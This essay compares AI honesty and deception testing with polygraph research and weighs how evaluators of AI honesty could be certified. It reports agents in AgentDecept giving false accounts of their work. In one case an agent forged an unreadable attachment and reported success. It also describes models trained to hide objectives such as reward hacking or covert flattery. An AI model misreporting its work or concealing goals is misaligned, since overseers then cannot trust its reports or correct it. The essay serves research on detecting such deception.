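Some lies can be checked without deciding what a model believes. AI agents carry out tasks with software tools and then report what they did, and these reports can be compared with the software's records. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, with added pressures such as a broken file or a limit on searches. Each task had a matching version without the pressure.

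One agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported success. The task included no instruction to lie. The test did not count agents as deceptive if they failed and said so.

Results varied widely, and Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports among the cases with a clear verdict. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models tested, judged the cases. The verdicts do not seem to have favored it much, because its own deception rate was among the higher ones, but a human check would still be useful.

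The researchers also trained probes on these records, in an experiment they call preliminary. They replayed each record through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations, not on those of the agents that had written the reports.

### How the polygraph and AI honesty tests are alike

These studies evaluate AI systems, not polygraphs, so the comparison that follows is an inference from two separate bodies of research.

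Both fields have trouble establishing who lied. Polygraph researchers use confessions, which often depend on the test result, or staged thefts, in which little is at stake. AI researchers have to work out what a model believes, and telling it to play a part may change that belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had so much trouble getting it to drop the claim that they thought it might have updated its belief, in which case the false statement was not a lie. The records in AgentDecept avoid much of this difficulty, as urine tests did in the Oklahoma study of voice stress analysis, but they cover only claims about what an agent saw and did.

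Polygraphs and AI honesty tests also both rely on indirect signals. A truthful person may sweat from fear of a false accusation, and an honest model may produce suspicious activations because it broke a formatting rule. AI researchers can separate these causes more cleanly, as von Klinski and colleagues did with square brackets. Polygraph examiners can't as easily remove a suspect's fear of being disbelieved without changing anything else.

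Knowing about the test can change the result of both a polygraph and an AI honesty evaluation. A person taking a polygraph always knows it is a test, and the examiner may try to strengthen their belief that the machine works. An AI evaluator usually wants the model to treat the situation as real. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or engineer. A model that recognizes a test might play along with the fiction and appear less honest than it is in ordinary use, or behave more carefully and appear more honest.

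Police departments and employers pay for many polygraph examinations, and a client with a suspect in mind may welcome a failed test, whereas AI developers usually want their models to pass. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes frontier AI developers as largely controlling what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Commercial pressure in AI testing is therefore more likely to hide deception than to produce false accusations. Governments and charities also fund some of this work. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, published a proposal for AI companies to pool money for independent assessments because charitable funding was unpredictable and insufficient.

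Researchers with a stake in the results publish many of the studies in both fields. The American Polygraph Association's 2011 survey relied heavily on work by its own committee members. In AI, Smith and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, and the report by Hopkins and colleagues appeared on Anthropic's research blog. Both groups published discouraging findings, which is some evidence against a bias toward success. AI researchers also often release their data and code, which allowed Cooney and colleagues to correct the Apollo probe's detection rate.

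### What researchers can do with a model but not a person

An AI model can be copied, which makes the MASK design possible. One copy answers under pressure and another answers the neutral question, and neither conversation affects the other. A human suspect cannot unhear an accusation. Polygraph research has mostly left open whether two examiners who each conduct a whole examination of the same person would get similar results. Copying could settle the equivalent question for AI evaluators, because ten of them could each examine an identical copy of a model.

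Researchers can also easily rerun a test many times. This shows how much of a result was luck, but it does not broaden the evidence. A thousand answers from one model still come from one model, just as thousands of scored polygraph results came from the same 100 examinations. Repetition measures reliability, so it will not expose a detector that has learned to recognize rule-breaking instead of dishonesty, because that detector will make the same mistake every time.

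The largest advantage over polygraph research is that researchers can train a model to hold a secret they have chosen, so they know the truth before the test begins and do not need a confession. They can also train similar models without the secret to count false positives. Polygraph researchers cannot give a person a real guilty secret and years of motive to hide it, or create an otherwise identical innocent person for comparison.

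These advantages depend on access. A company can decide who gets a copy of its model and whether they can see its activations. Polygraph examiners need the cooperation of the person they test, but they do not need permission from a manufacturer that has an interest in the result.

### Planted objectives as a proficiency test

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue and conceal a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model instead of doing what its developers want. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

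The exercise resembles the proficiency tests that clinical laboratories take, because the organizers knew the answer and the auditors did not. It shows that a skilled team can sometimes find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to establish an error rate. If the four teams were a random sample of auditors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent. The exercise is also hard to repeat, since auditors who know the answer cannot take the same test again.

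Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built a larger set of 56 models that an AI agent could audit repeatedly. They trained each model to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. When the agent could only talk with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent.

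The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. An accreditor could therefore make the same evaluator look competent or incompetent by choosing different models.

AuditBench would also need changes before anyone could use it to certify evaluators. Every model in it has a planted behavior, so it cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a model that has none. The scoring is also lenient, because an auditor gets ten guesses and loses no credit for nine false accusations if the tenth is right. A proficiency test should include models without planted behaviors and penalize wrong accusations.

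It is uncertain how closely planted cases resemble deception that arises on its own. A model that falsely denies a planted objective can behave much like one that falsely denies an objective it acquired in ordinary training, but its internal activity may differ. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the narrow training used to plant behaviors changes a small and recognizable part of a model's activity, so these behaviors may be easier to find than ones that developed more diffusely.

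Some models with planted secrets may not be lying when they deny them, because a model trained to deny something might come to believe the denial or repeat it by rote. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a detector that found no lie in those models may have been right.

To include a lie in a test of AI lie detection, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore contain only lies that some current method can reveal, and it may leave out the ones that matter most.

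A poor score on planted cases is good evidence against an evaluator or tool, provided the cases are sound, but a good score is weaker evidence that the evaluator or tool would detect natural deception. Polygraph tests on staged thefts have the same limitation, although AI researchers can vary the secret, the model and the training method. They could also add cases like those in AgentDecept, where agents misreported their work without being trained to.

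### Whether anyone certifies honesty evaluators

As of early December 2026, no organization appears to certify people or firms specifically to test AI systems for honesty. The closest credentials and proposals cover AI auditing or evaluation in general.

California moved further than other states in September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which had stalled in 2025 and sets standards for independent verification organizations, and a second law that creates a registry of AI evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, CalMatters). A registry can help a buyer find an evaluator, but a listing is not evidence that the evaluator is accurate.

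In the same month, AI companies agreed to a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies or what counts as independent. Avani Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap matters because two developers could satisfy the accord with assessments of very different quality.

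Evaluators also have voluntary rules. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, follows practices based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These practices are meant to ensure transparency and integrity, but they do not certify that an evaluator can tell an honest model from a deceptive one.

### When a credential would outrun the evidence

The American Polygraph Association accredited schools and supported licensing laws long before it required published accuracy studies for test formats. Credentials could also come before evidence of accuracy in AI honesty testing, and customers might take a credential that covered only training and procedure as a sign that the verdicts were right. An evaluator could run the MASK benchmark exactly as designed, report a low lie rate and deserve to pass an examination on the method. A regulator might then read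 "certified honesty evaluation" as evidence that the model would not deceive its users.

The risk would be greater if the credential were based only on familiar kinds of lie. If a certifier tested evaluators only on models instructed to lie, their detectors might be right about 85 percent of the time. In the more worrying case of a model that had learned to hide something during training, the same detectors might be close to guessing.

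Whether a credential is reasonable also depends on how people use the verdict. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach. A credential could be reasonable now for people who use detectors to decide what to investigate next, but not for people who declare models honest.

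This distinction matters more when lies are rare, for the same reason that rare spies are a problem for polygraph screening. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 10 of them lies, and an evaluator uses a probe with the corrected Apollo figures. The probe would catch about 7 of the lies, miss the other 3, and flag about 100 honest answers. The flags could help an investigator who can check all 107, but a headline that the probe had caught the model lying 107 times would be badly wrong.

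Even if a credential is based on good evidence at first, that evidence could become outdated as the models change. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Cooney and colleagues had to train most of their detectors separately for each model, so an error rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

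### Design choices that could prevent this

The most important safeguard would be to score evaluators on cases whose answers they do not know. The nearest existing example is a summer 2026 contest, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). Teams used datasets that others had prepared to build lie detectors for models that the organizers had induced to lie in different ways. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the contest ranked detectors by their average score on ten datasets held back from the teams. The research group EleutherAI, which competed, said it had tried hundreds of variants of its detectors on more than 30 datasets.

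The contest ranked detectors instead of certifying evaluators. Its measure does not depend on a cutoff, so a high rank does not show how many honest answers a detector would flag in practice. An average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of lie. A certifier would need to set a minimum score for each kind of lie and require evaluators to fix their cutoffs beforehand.

A hidden case is no longer useful once its answer gets out, and testing an evaluator takes many of them. An evaluator would have to clear 59 honest models in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its false positive rate is below 5 percent. Copies of one model would not count as separate cases, and training dozens of different models takes time, money and computing power.

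Certification could also require evaluators to publish their error rates, listing missed lies, false positives and inconclusive results separately for each kind of lie. The averages in the Association's rule on validated techniques show how much detail a single figure can leave out. Published rates would let a buyer see that an evaluator was good at checking agents' reports but poor at finding hidden objectives. However, evaluators might avoid difficult cases to protect their figures, so they would all need to be tested on comparable cases. Buyers may also remember only an evaluator's best figure.

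Both measures need an accreditor independent of evaluators and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers only independence from developers. Its conditions are that developers do not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depends on the findings. These conditions would not stop evaluators from setting themselves an easy test, the same risk that arises when polygraph schools help vet their own accreditation standards.

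The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Assigning auditors would remove their incentive to please the companies that would otherwise choose them. But a government body could come under political pressure, which the proposal describes as a growing problem for federal agencies.

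Expertise would also be scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organizations testing frontier AI for safety probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on it. An accreditor would have to hire from this small group and then keep them away from decisions about former colleagues. If it hired none of them, it might not notice when its hidden cases were badly made.

Finally, a credential could expire unless its holder showed accuracy again on new cases. Alabama's polygraph examiners, by contrast, can renew their licenses every year without another test. For AI, the renewal test should include recent models and kinds of lie that were not in the previous test. A certification for AI agents called AIUC-1 is a partial precedent. According to Desai, it includes quarterly retesting, but this tests the agents and not the judgment of the people who assess them.

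Frequent retesting would favor large firms that can afford it, and a hard new test might leave few certified evaluators just when a law required developers to hire one. The accreditor would then face pressure to lower the pass mark. It could instead let the honesty credential lapse for everyone and keep certifying the skills it can still measure, such as checking an agent's report against its records. Developers would then have to accept a period in which nobody could certify their models as honest.
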